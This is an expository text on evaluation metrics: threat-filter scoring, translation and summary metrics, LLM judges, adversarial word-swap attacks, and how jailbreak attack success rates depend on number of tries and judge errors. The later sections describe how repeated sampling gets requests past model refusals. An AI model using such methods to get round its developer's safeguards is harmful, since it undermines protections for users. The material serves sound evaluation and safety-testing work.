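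Axioms also settle the choice of metric less firmly than the theorem might suggest, because researchers choose different ones. Hand and colleagues describe a 2015 paper by Fabrizio Sebastiani whose axioms led to a metric that, when both classes are present, equals the sum of the two classes' recalls minus one. This is balanced accuracy on a different scale, and it ranks filter B far above A, while the Matthews coefficient ranks A above B. Gösgens and colleagues mark balanced accuracy down partly because it changes if the true and predicted labels swap places. That is hard to see as a defect when scoring a threat filter, since the true labels and the filter's guesses play different roles.

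Choosing a metric to fit the problem can be difficult because people may not know how much weight to give each kind of mistake, or may disagree about it. The weights may also leave out something that matters, as Hand and colleagues acknowledge. But using a metric without stated weights doesn't avoid the question of how serious each mistake is. Of the 26 measures in their table, only the weighted error rate and $F_\beta$ let the user set the weights. A service that considers a missed threat ten times as bad as a false alarm, and follows the general advice to use the Matthews coefficient, would choose filter A. Its mistakes would then have a total weight of 255 per thousand messages instead of 105. This is a strong reason for anyone with a particular use in mind to begin with weights, even rough ones, and to keep the axioms for public rankings whose users are unknown.

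Researchers who publish results for unknown users can also report the whole confusion matrix, so that each reader can calculate a cost. If there is only room for a few numbers, Opitz suggests the recall for each class, because readers can use it to estimate precision under a different class mix, but they can't work out recall from old precision figures. For example, Filter B catches 90% of threats and flags 5.8% of harmless messages. In a service where one message in 200 is a threat, its precision would fall from 45% to about 7%, and moderators would read roughly 14 flagged messages for every threat they found.

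## Scoring a system that writes text

Unlike a threat filter's decision, a translation or summary can have many correct versions. A translator working on a message about a meeting could write "the meeting was moved to Friday" or "they rescheduled it for Friday", and readers would learn the same thing. Most of the older metrics measure how close the system's text is to a human-written reference, which is only one of the acceptable versions, so the output can differ from the reference because it is wrong or because it is correct but worded differently.

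### Counting shared words

BLEU measures how much of the system's text also appears in the reference. It compares n-grams, which are runs of one to four words. For each length $n$, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that match one in the reference. A rule called clipping lets each n-gram match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the output "the the the the" would have perfect single-word precision against any reference that contains "the", but clipping reduces it to 1/4 if the word occurs there only once.

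Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since the single word "Friday" matches perfectly. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, which lowers the score when the output's length $c$ is less than the reference's length $r$:

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

ROUGE asks the opposite question: how much of the reference appears in the output? ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the reference's words that the output contains, and ROUGE-2 recall is the same for word pairs. Here are both metrics for two outputs, one false and one acceptable, with "the meeting was moved to Friday" as the reference:

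| | "the meeting was not moved to Friday" | "they rescheduled it for Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| Words that match | 6 of 7 | 1 of 5 |
| Word pairs that match | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Three-word runs that match | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Four-word runs that match | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.819 |
| BLEU with smoothing | 0.411 | 0.087 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

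The false sentence has perfect ROUGE-1 recall because it contains every word of the reference. Adding words to an output can never lower recall, so a system can raise it by writing more. Many researchers therefore report ROUGE F1, but this helps little here because the false sentence still has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.923.

Both sentences should score zero under the BLEU formula, because neither shares a four-word run with the reference. BLEU works better on a whole test set, where the program adds up the matches from all the sentences before calculating the precisions. For single sentences, programs use smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive values. The scores in the table use the default smoothing in SacreBLEU, a widely used program, which counts half a match for the shortest run length with no matches, a quarter for the next, and so on.

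Two other overlap metrics penalize differences in wording less. METEOR also counts matches between word stems and between listed synonyms, so "rescheduled" could match "moved" if the synonym list links them. chrF compares runs of up to six characters, so "moving" partly matches "moved", which is useful in languages whose words have many endings. The extra "not" still lowers either score only slightly.

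Overlap metrics cost almost nothing to run and need no training data. The main expense is the references, and adding more only partly helps. With "they rescheduled it for Friday" as a second reference, the acceptable sentence would get a perfect BLEU score, but the false one would still score 0.411.

### Comparing meanings with trained models

BERTScore looks for similar words instead of identical ones. A language model turns each word of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its sentence. For each of the $m$ word vectors $o_i$ in the output, the metric finds the most similar vector $r_j$ in the reference, and then it averages the similarities:

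$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\,\cos(o_i,r_j)$$

BERTScore represents each word in the output and in a reference text as a vector. It matches each output word to the reference word whose vector has the highest cosine with its own. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average of these highest cosines over the output's words is a form of precision. Matching each reference word to the output instead gives recall, and the usual score is the F1 of the two.

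Suppose, for illustration, that words shared by the two texts have a similarity of 0.95, that "not" has 0.50 with its nearest match, that "rescheduled" has 0.80 with "moved", and that "they", "it" and "for" have 0.60 with their nearest matches. The false sentence then has a precision of 0.89 and the acceptable one 0.71. This gap is much smaller than the one between 6/7 and 1/5, but the false sentence still scores higher because "not" is only one of the seven words averaged.

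A learned metric can give a word like "not" more weight, because its developers fit it to human ratings. COMET-22 takes the source text, the output and the reference. Its developers started with XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on text in many languages, and adjusted it to predict people's scores for translations. The training data for COMET-22 include ratings from the 2017 to 2019 competitions at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). A related metric, COMETKiwi, works without a reference.

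Google's MetricX-25 uses a much larger model, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and ratings from 2015 to 2023. Its developers trained it first on overall quality ratings and then on a mixture that included error counts. In the error-counting scheme, annotators mark each mistake, and the score generally drops by 1 point for a minor one and 5 for a major one, so a translation with one major and two minor mistakes loses 7 points.

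Trained metrics run more slowly than BLEU, and the larger ones need specialised hardware. They also depend on ratings that are expensive to collect and cover only some kinds of text. Lavie and colleagues warn that these metrics do worse in unfamiliar domains and tend to reproduce the quality differences between languages in their training data. If most translations into a rare language in that data were bad, the metric is likely to score a good new one too low.

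### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge can use references and ratings to train on, but it needs neither. The tester writes a prompt containing the source, the output and instructions, and a program reads the verdict from the reply.

Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, settled on the simplest kind of prompt, which asks for a quality score without a list of errors or a justification. They ran it on GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Scoring the translations in the 2026 WMT test took 68.2 million tokens (word pieces) of input and 10.7 million of output, even though they sent up to 20 passages at a time to save tokens.

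A longer prompt asks the judge to find mistakes before giving a score. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) describes TransRubric, whose judge lists each problem with its type and severity and then gives a score from 0 to 100. Developers can use the list to see what to fix, and readers can check whether the mistakes are real.

In a pairwise comparison, a judge is shown two outputs and chooses the better one. The order of the outputs can sway the judge, so the prompt in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) includes an instruction to ignore which translation is labeled A. It is more reliable to run the comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a win only if the same output wins both times.

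The same lead in score can mean different things with different judges. Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a lead one translation system needs over another before there is an 80% chance that human ratings also show a significant difference. With the same prompt, the required lead was 6.1 points when GPT-4.1 was the judge, 3.7 for Claude 4, 1.9 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.37 for Llama 4 Maverick. For BLEU, on its 100-point scale, it was 3.0. The required lead can also change when a provider updates a model without changing its name. Testers should record the exact version and keep the old outputs, so that a new judge can score old and new systems together.

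Judges may also favour text from their own model family. The results in *Hy-MT3* contain a possible case. TransRubric averaged the scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model, and the highest average, 94.1, went to translations by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its reasoning mode. GEMBA, a second judging method, used an OpenAI model and ranked the same translations fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 first. But DeepSeek came only fifth among the systems that translated without reasoning, so self-preference isn't the only possible explanation. A tester can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a family that has no system in the comparison.

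Tencent's team also compared TransRubric with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. When TransRubric scored a translation ten times, the standard deviation averaged 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the ten annotators' scores. Because this compares repeated scores from one judge with scores from ten different people, it is evidence of consistency but little evidence of accuracy. To test accuracy, the team compared each rater's preferences between pairs of translations with a standard based on experts' revisions of the annotators' scores. TransRubric agreed with the standard in 59.9% of pairs, and the average annotator in 54.7%. Many of the pairs were evidently too close for anyone to rank reliably.

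### How well the metrics agree with people

Every year WMT runs a competition for metrics as well as for translation systems. People rate the translations, the metrics score them, and the organisers measure how well the scores agree with the ratings.

The 2025 competition covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. The texts were news, short stories, social media posts and transcripts of speech, and the organisers chose passages they expected to be hard to translate. For 14 of the pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then rated it from 0 to 100. For the other two, they used the error-counting scheme.

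The organisers measured agreement at two levels. At the system level, a metric should reach the same conclusions as people about which translation system is better. For each pair of systems, they calculated a p-value from the human scores, $p_h$, and another from the metric's scores, $p_m$. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, and a value near 1 that the second is. Soft pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs of

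$$1-|p_h-p_m|.$$

If people are almost sure that the first system is better ($p_h=0.02$) but the metric's scores don't clearly favour either system ($p_m=0.40$), that pair contributes 0.62. At the passage level, the 2025 organisers counted how often a metric ranked two translations of the same passage the same way the annotators did, including ties.

WMT (2026) changed the design, listing 21 language pairs and naming eight as priorities for teams that couldn't process them all. Annotators still marked errors and gave scores from 0 to 100, but they now saw three translations at once. The organisers replaced references that professionals had written from scratch with machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. The passage-level measure became a correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in metric scores.

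The 2025 figures below are Lavie and colleagues' averages over the 14 language pairs with references. The 2026 figures are official results for the eight priority pairs, which *Hy-MT3* reproduces. spBLEU is BLEU calculated on word pieces instead of words.

| Metric | 2025, systems | 2025, passages | 2026, systems | 2026, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
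| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |

The 2025 results surprised the organisers. Learned metrics had done well in earlier years, but this time general-purpose LLM judges were best at comparing systems, and metrics based on overlap or word similarity were best at comparing translations of a single passage. MetricX-25, a learned metric, scored 0.711 on the first task and 0.530 on the second. A judge that is poor at comparing translations of a passage can still compare systems well, because its errors on individual passages partly cancel out when averaged. The organisers suggested that the long, difficult passages and the wider range of languages might have contributed to the results, but they had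 no firm explanation.

The passage-level figures call for caution because one of the control metrics scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1, without using the source or the reference. Its only input is the translation, so it can't measure whether the meaning is right.

By 2026 LLM judges led at both levels. The newer models are probably better judges, but the figures for the two years aren't directly comparable. COMET-22 is the same model in both years, and its system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.862, so the test must have changed a good deal. The new references may have helped the overlap metrics too, since a corrected machine translation probably shares more wording with other machine translations than a human translation does.

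In the Tencent team's own table, an LLM judge built on Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.697 over the two levels, below the 0.746 of chrF, a conventional metric. This contradicts the team's statement that all the LLM-based evaluators clearly outperform conventional metrics. The team's TransRubric had the highest average, 0.832, just ahead of a plain Gemini 3.6 Flash judge with 0.830. TransRubric also ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash in that test, but the comparisons of translation systems in *Hy-MT3* used the DeepSeek and Qwen judges, so the 0.832 is not direct evidence that those comparisons are reliable.

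LLM judges that agree well with people on single items may still rank two similar systems differently than people do. *METC* (2026) compares programs that identify and label the corrections in an edited text. Two LLM judges agreed with professional annotators on 62% to 71% of labels, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Yet on English texts, the annotators rated the new program slightly below an older one called ERRANT, while both judges rated it slightly above.

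### Where translation metrics go wrong

Some developers train a translation system to score well on a particular metric, or have the system write many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking might favour systems that choose among candidates in this way. Lavie and colleagues tested for the effect by leaving out every system that could plausibly have been tuned to a metric. COMET-22's system-level agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756, while that of BLEU and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. BLEU was probably less affected because few developers still try to raise it. It is better to evaluate a system with a different metric from the one used to build it.

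Poor references mainly make metrics less reliable when those metrics depend closely on them. In 2025, the human reference for English to Russian ranked only about tenth among 19 entries when annotators rated it alongside the machine translations. Lavie and colleagues found that system-level agreement was lower for language pairs with weak references than for pairs with strong ones, by 0.15 for BLEU, 0.04 for COMET-22 and 0.03 for GPT-4.1. References are likely to fall behind machine translations more often as systems improve. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machine translations now surpass human references on measures of accuracy.

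The organisers also checked whether metrics can detect very bad translations, defined as those that annotators rated below 10 out of 100. Some systems had written Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic, or had answered in the wrong dialect of Arabic. For each metric, the organisers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 for detecting such translations, which is more help than a metric would get in real use. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached an F1 of 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, MetricX-25 49% and chrF 17%. A service whose main concern is unusable output should therefore test for it directly, for instance by checking the alphabet, which takes a few lines of code.

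Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold, which can be hard to choose in advance. Garland and Berger entered a 2026 task that required metrics to pick out error-free passages. The annotation scheme was new, so the previous year's best threshold might no longer fit. They therefore looked for a prompt whose results changed little when the threshold moved, even if its best result was slightly lower. A company that releases translations without human review faces the same choice whenever its texts change.

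### When judges stop separating good summaries

An LLM judge can also become useless by giving everything nearly full marks. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) noticed this in *Preserving What Matters* while choosing among newer and cheaper models for summarising documents. They asked a judge to score summaries by five models from 1 to 10. Average scores ranged from 9.01 to 9.42 on research papers, 9.00 to 9.34 on government reports and 9.23 to 9.55 on patents. On the separate score for avoiding invented content, every model averaged at least 9.97. On 445 contracts, with eight models and scores up to 1, the averages for invented content differed by only 0.002.

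Fahimi and colleagues call this saturation. They had no independent human ranking of the models, so nobody can tell from these data whether the judge missed real differences or the summaries were about equally good. Either way, such scores are little help in choosing a model. With thousands of documents, a gap of 0.02 might be statistically significant without mattering to any reader.

Their remedy is to have a model list the facts in the source before anyone writes a summary, and to mark each one as a main point or a supporting detail. One of the resulting scores, the fact preservation score, is

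$$\text{FPS}=\frac{\text{main facts kept}}{\text{all main facts}}\times\left(1-\frac{\text{details kept}}{\text{all details}}\right).$$

A summary that keeps 8 of 10 main facts and leaves out 15 of 20 details scores 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. On the contracts, the eight models scored from 0.16 to 0.50.

A wider range of scores is useful only if it reflects quality, since random numbers would also spread the models out. There are two reasons to doubt that it does. First, on a set of screenshots that people had also summarised, the human summaries came second to last on this score and last on a similar one for questions answered. The formula may reward a brevity that the human writers weren't aiming for. Second, GPT-4.1 both listed the facts and judged the summaries, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini came first on all three of the new scores for contracts. GPT-4.1-mini may really be better at the task,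 but some of its lead could come from GPT-4.1 favouring a related model. The item-by-item results are still useful because they show which facts a summary dropped.

In the same study, when the models had to summarise several related documents in 100 words, the judge gave the highest overall score to the model that broke the limit most often. The judge also lowered its scores for avoiding invented content by about 5 points on average. Fahimi and colleagues attribute this drop to the judge mistaking omitted details for unsupported claims. A program that counts words can catch summaries that break the limit. To catch the mistaken penalties, a tester can read a few low-scoring summaries and check whether they contain the inventions that the judge reports.

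### Why a metric may not carry over to another task

Two good translations have most of their content in common because each has to convey everything in the source, but two good summaries may keep different facts because each leaves most of the source out. Low overlap with a reference is therefore weaker evidence against a summary than against a translation. ROUGE scores also depend on the type of document. Fahimi and colleagues found that the scores were about twice as high for government reports as for company earnings calls, even though the summaries were of comparable quality. In all four of their comparisons, the model with the highest ROUGE score was different from the one the LLM judge rated best.

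In question answering, one word can determine whether an answer is correct. Suppose the question is "Which day is the meeting?" and the reference answer is "Friday". The answer "The team has moved it to Friday" is correct, but only one of its seven words matches the reference, so its word overlap is low. The wrong answer "Thursday" has no overlap, but BERTScore may rate it highly because the names of weekdays appear in similar sentences and so have similar vectors. COMETKiwi is even less suitable because it was trained to score translations of a source text. If the source is a question, it may score a restatement of the question above an answer. An LLM judge given the question, the reference and the answer can avoid all three mistakes.

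Story writing gives a system the most freedom. In *OpenMEVA*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) collected human ratings of 2,000 machine-written stories and found that even the best metrics of the time correlated with those ratings at below 0.5. Metrics trained on some models' output also worked poorly on other models' output. These results are dated, because the metrics and the models that wrote the stories predate today's language models, and LLM judges now do much of the scoring.

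Guan and colleagues' way of testing metrics is still useful and needs no human ratings. They took stories written by people and damaged them in one respect at a time, for example by reversing cause and effect or inserting a "not". A good metric should give the damaged story a lower score. They also made harmless changes, such as swapping in a synonym or removing a comma, which should leave the score about the same. The metrics of 2021 gave lower scores for repeated sentences but often failed to do so for contradictions and events in the wrong order, and a few typos or synonyms were enough to shift their scores. Someone who wants to use a metric on a new kind of text can run the same test on a few dozen examples in an afternoon.

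## Measuring resistance to deliberate attack

Suppose that people who send threats learn to reword them, and the messaging service retests its filters on reworded versions of all 50 threats. Filter A still catches 20 of the 25 threats it caught before, and filter B still catches 30 of its 45. Each filter also misses every threat it missed before.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts to cause a failure that succeed. Nobody needs to attack a filter that already lets the message through, so testers often count only the inputs that the system handled correctly at first. The attack then succeeds 5 times out of 25 against A, or 20%, and 15 times out of 45 against B, or 33%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the system still gets right. On the 50 threats, it is 40% for A and 60% for B. A looks better on the first metric and B on the second because accuracy under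 attack also depends on how well each filter did before:

$$\text{accuracy under attack}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

The catch rate under attack is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.9 × 0.667 = 0.6 for B. B loses a larger share of its catches, but it still catches more than A because it caught many more before the attack.

The result also depends on the denominator, which papers often leave unclear. Here are five counts from the same test:

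| What the testers count | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats newly let through, out of those caught before | 5/25 = 20% | 15/45 = 33% |
| Threats newly let through, out of all threats | 5/50 = 10% | 15/50 = 30% |
| All threats let through after rewording, out of all threats | 30/50 = 60% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Threats still caught, out of all threats | 20/50 = 40% | 30/50 = 60% |
| Messages still classified correctly, out of all messages | 965/1,000 = 96.5% | 925/1,000 = 92.5% |

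A paper could call any of the first three rows an attack success rate, but the third ranks the filters in the opposite order from the other two. The last row is accuracy under attack for the whole test. The attack hardly changes it, because 950 of the messages are harmless and were not reworded.

The service and the people it protects need to know the share of threats still caught under attack, which favours B. An engineer who wants to improve B needs the attack success rate, because it shows that a third of B's catches depend on wording that a sender can change. The attack success rate is a poor guide for a buyer, since a filter that catches only one threat and keeps catching it under attack scores a perfect 0%. For filter C, which catches nothing, the rate is undefined because it requires dividing zero by zero.

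If a missed threat again counts as $c$ false alarms, the total harm after the attack is $30c+5$ for A and $20c+55$ for B. B now does less harm than A only when $c$ is above 5, compared with 2.5 before the attack.

### Whether the altered text still means the same

An attack success rate does not measure the quality of the altered text. Suppose moderators read the 15 reworded messages that newly got past B and find that 6 are no longer threats. The attack then succeeded only 9 times. Its success rate is 20% (9 of 45) if the testers count the other 6 as failures, or 23% (9 of 39) if they drop them.

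*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that swap words for synonyms, both with high published success rates. Depending on the use, an altered text may have to meet up to four conditions: it keeps the meaning, adds no grammatical errors, stays close to the original letter by letter, and doesn't look tampered with. People rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, where 4 meant "agree", and the average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". This counted as a success because the system's classification changed from positive to negative, although a human reader might well judge the altered text negative too.

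The researchers then reran TextFooler with a grammar checker and stricter limits on similarity of meaning, which they had set using human ratings. They attacked BERT, trained separately for each dataset. The first three datasets below contain reviews, which BERT had to label as positive or negative. In the other two, it had to decide how one sentence bears on the truth of another.

| Dataset | Meaning kept, original limits | Meaning kept, strict limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits |
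|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attacks' success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The limit on how far a replacement word could differ from the original contributed most to the drop. Removing that limit raised the success rate on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

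Loose limits had also distorted the comparison between the attacks. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues gave both the same limits, GeneticAttack succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with the loose limits and 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones. The second gap is small enough to be chance on 1,000 inputs. GeneticAttack also queried the model far more often, about 4,432 times compared with 27 under the strict limits, so a comparison that left out the number of queries would make it look better than it is.

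The low rates under strict limits don't mean that BERT was safe, because they cover only synonym swaps and the automatic limits probably also rejected some swaps that a reader would accept. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that some uses need looser conditions. For example, someone sending a threat doesn't care about grammar as long as the recipient understands the message, so the service should ignore style and ask people only whether each altered message is still a threat.

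Later studies also found many invalid texts, though the share depends on what readers were asked. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults chose the dataset's label for 88.8% of the original texts, but for only 71.9% of the texts altered by nine word-swapping attacks. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (2023), Chen, Gao and colleagues set a stricter standard. Annotators accepted a text only if it kept both the label and the meaning of the part that determined the label. On average, 20.0% to 31.5% of the texts from three kinds of attack passed.

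### How large the change is

Chen and colleagues think that research on attacks has concentrated on beating defences and told people too little about the model in front of them. They propose evaluation centred on the model, which covers eight kinds of change, from typos to altered sentence structure, and reports a score at each size of change. They measure size in three ways:

$$D_c=\frac{\text{characters changed}}{\text{all characters}}\qquad D_w=\frac{\text{words changed}}{\text{all words}}\qquad D_s=1-\cos(x,x')$$

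In the third formula, $x$ and $x'$ are vectors that represent the meanings of the original and altered sentences. The formulas can give different values for the same typo. Changing "I will hurt you" to "I will hvrt you" alters 1 of 15 characters, counting spaces, so $D_c$ is 0.07, but it alters 1 of 4 words, so $D_w$ is 0.25. The framework uses $D_c$ for typos by attackers and $D_w$ for ordinary users' typos and for word swaps.

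A size limit is meant to keep out texts that no longer mean the same. To check this, annotators judged 50 successful alterations of each kind at each size. These are the shares they accepted for three of the kinds:

| Size of change | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos by attackers | 96% | 94% | 26% | 6% | 2% |
| Synonyms | 44% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| Word endings, such as "watch" to "watched" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

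Larger changes were usually less valid than smaller ones of the same kind, but size is a poor guide to validity when comparing different kinds. A size limit of 0.1 would admit typos that are mostly valid and synonyms that are mostly invalid, while excluding many harmless changes to word endings. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work could weight the scores by how often people accept the texts, which would directly account for these differences in validity.

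They also calculate two scores at each size. The worst-case score counts an input as correct only if the model handles every altered version correctly, while the average score is the share of versions it handles correctly. If a filter catches 99 of 100 versions of a threat, its average score for that threat is 0.99 and its worst-case score is 0. The average suits a system whose users make accidental typos, while the worst case suits one with attackers who can keep trying. At large sizes, however, most attacks reduce the worst-case score to nearly zero for every model, so it barely distinguishes between them.

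To get one number for each kind of change, the framework combines the scores $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$, ordered from the largest change to the smallest. It starts with $V_1=\theta_1$ and then repeats

$$V_t=\beta V_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\theta_t.$$

With five sizes and $\beta=0.5$, the smallest change gets half the weight and the two largest get a sixteenth each. The paper advises a smaller $\beta$ for high-stakes uses so that large changes count for more, but in this formula a smaller $\beta$ makes them count for less. Anyone following that advice should calculate the weights first.

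### How many tries the attacker gets

With language models that write text, testers often study jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Models choose their words partly at random, so one request can bring a refusal the first time and an answer the second. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes two ways to count successes. Suppose that testers make $N$ tries at each of $G$ requests, and let $I_{d,n}$ be 1 if try $n$ at request $d$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. Then

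$$\text{ASR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{GN}\sum_{d}\sum_{n}I_{d,n}\qquad\qquad \text{ASR}_{@N}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{d}\max_{n}I_{d,n}.$$

Testers can measure an attack's success rate as either the share of tries that succeed or the share of requests for which at least one try succeeds. If they make 10 tries at each of 50 requests, and succeed once on 20 requests and never on the other 30, the first rate is 20/500, or 4%, and the second is 20/50, or 40%.

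*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by researchers at Microsoft, explains when two attack success rates can be compared. Each rate estimates an underlying probability, which is defined by three choices: the goals (which requests matter), the conditions (what the attacker knows, may change and may repeat) and the success criterion (which responses count as failures of the system). A comparison makes sense only if the two probabilities are worth comparing and each rate estimates its own accurately. The paper gives the example of a medical trial in which more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one. That result would not show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

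The same mistake occurred in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023. The reported success rates were 0.89 and 0.31. For the first attack, the testers collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the second attack, they collected one response. Even if a request has only a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

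$$1-(1-0.01)^{392}\approx 0.98.$$

The same attack would succeed on 1% of such requests with one try and on 98% with 392 tries. The two published rates therefore can't show which attack is more effective. A fairer test would also give the second attack 392 tries.

A reader also can't convert between the single-try success rate and the rate of succeeding at least once in 49 tries without knowing how the chance of success varies between requests. If each of 100 requests has a 20% chance per try, the single-try rate is 0.20, and nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 tries. If 20 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the single-try rate is also 0.20, but 49 tries don't raise it. When the Microsoft researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, the single-try rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The rate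 for 49 tries rose because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Repeating an unaltered request can therefore look like a powerful attack. An earlier study compared 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 tries each, against a baseline of one try at the unaltered request. The Microsoft researchers sent those unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreaks' apparent strength came from the extra tries.

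Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two attacks in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by changing the number of tries. On 50 requests to Vicuna, another small open model, an attack that rewords requests scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, and another, DeepInception, scored 32% with one. When both were allowed up to five responses, the rewording attack scored 16% and DeepInception 66%. The change also reduced the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers recommend testing the unaltered request with as many tries as the attack gets, and plotting success against the number of tries.

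Some researchers make the count stricter instead. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt as successful only if it succeeds consistently over repeated evaluations, and reports that the success rate can fall sharply as the number of evaluations rises from one to ten. A prompt that works 80% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but would have only an 11% chance of succeeding in all ten. An attack's settings can also change its success rate, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a single figure is incomplete without the spread of results over the variants tested.

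The right number of tries in a test depends on how many the system allows. Suppose each new wording of a blocked threat has a 5% chance of getting past the filter. If the service suspends an account after three blocked messages, the sender has about a 14% chance of success. If it allows 100 tries, the chance is above 99%. The suspension rule may therefore protect users more than a better filter would, if senders can't open new accounts. These figures are for independent tries, and a sender who learns from each failure could do better.

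### Errors by the judge

A program can easily record whether a message got through a threat filter, but when a model writes text, a judge has to decide whether each response is a failure. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model.

The requests can make that decision meaningless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a set of 160 requests that were supposed to violate model providers' policies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers the acceptable ones is working properly, but the test counts its answers as successful attacks.

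Even with good requests, judges can score the same responses differently. Nguyen and colleagues tried an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. One judge counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and gave the attack 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A second judge, a language model, also checked whether the response was specific and convincing, and found 4 successes, or 2.7%. The attack ranked first of eight under the first judge and last under the second. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The first judge was clearly wrong to count those as successes, but nobody had checked the second judge's accuracy in this setting.

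Using one judge for every system doesn't make a comparison fair. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For one try per request, the Microsoft paper gives the expected result as

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha).$$

In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but it makes different mistakes on each system. The figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system's responses, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second's. The measured success rate is therefore 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 for the first system and 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 for the second. A reader would think the first system safer, although the only difference is in how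 the judge classifies their responses. Overall accuracy, the figure a tester is most likely to check, does not reveal this difference. The paper mentions a possible real case in which researchers found that their judges often mistook a distinctive safe response by the model Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

Testers can undo the distortion if they know the two error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which in the notation above is

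$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

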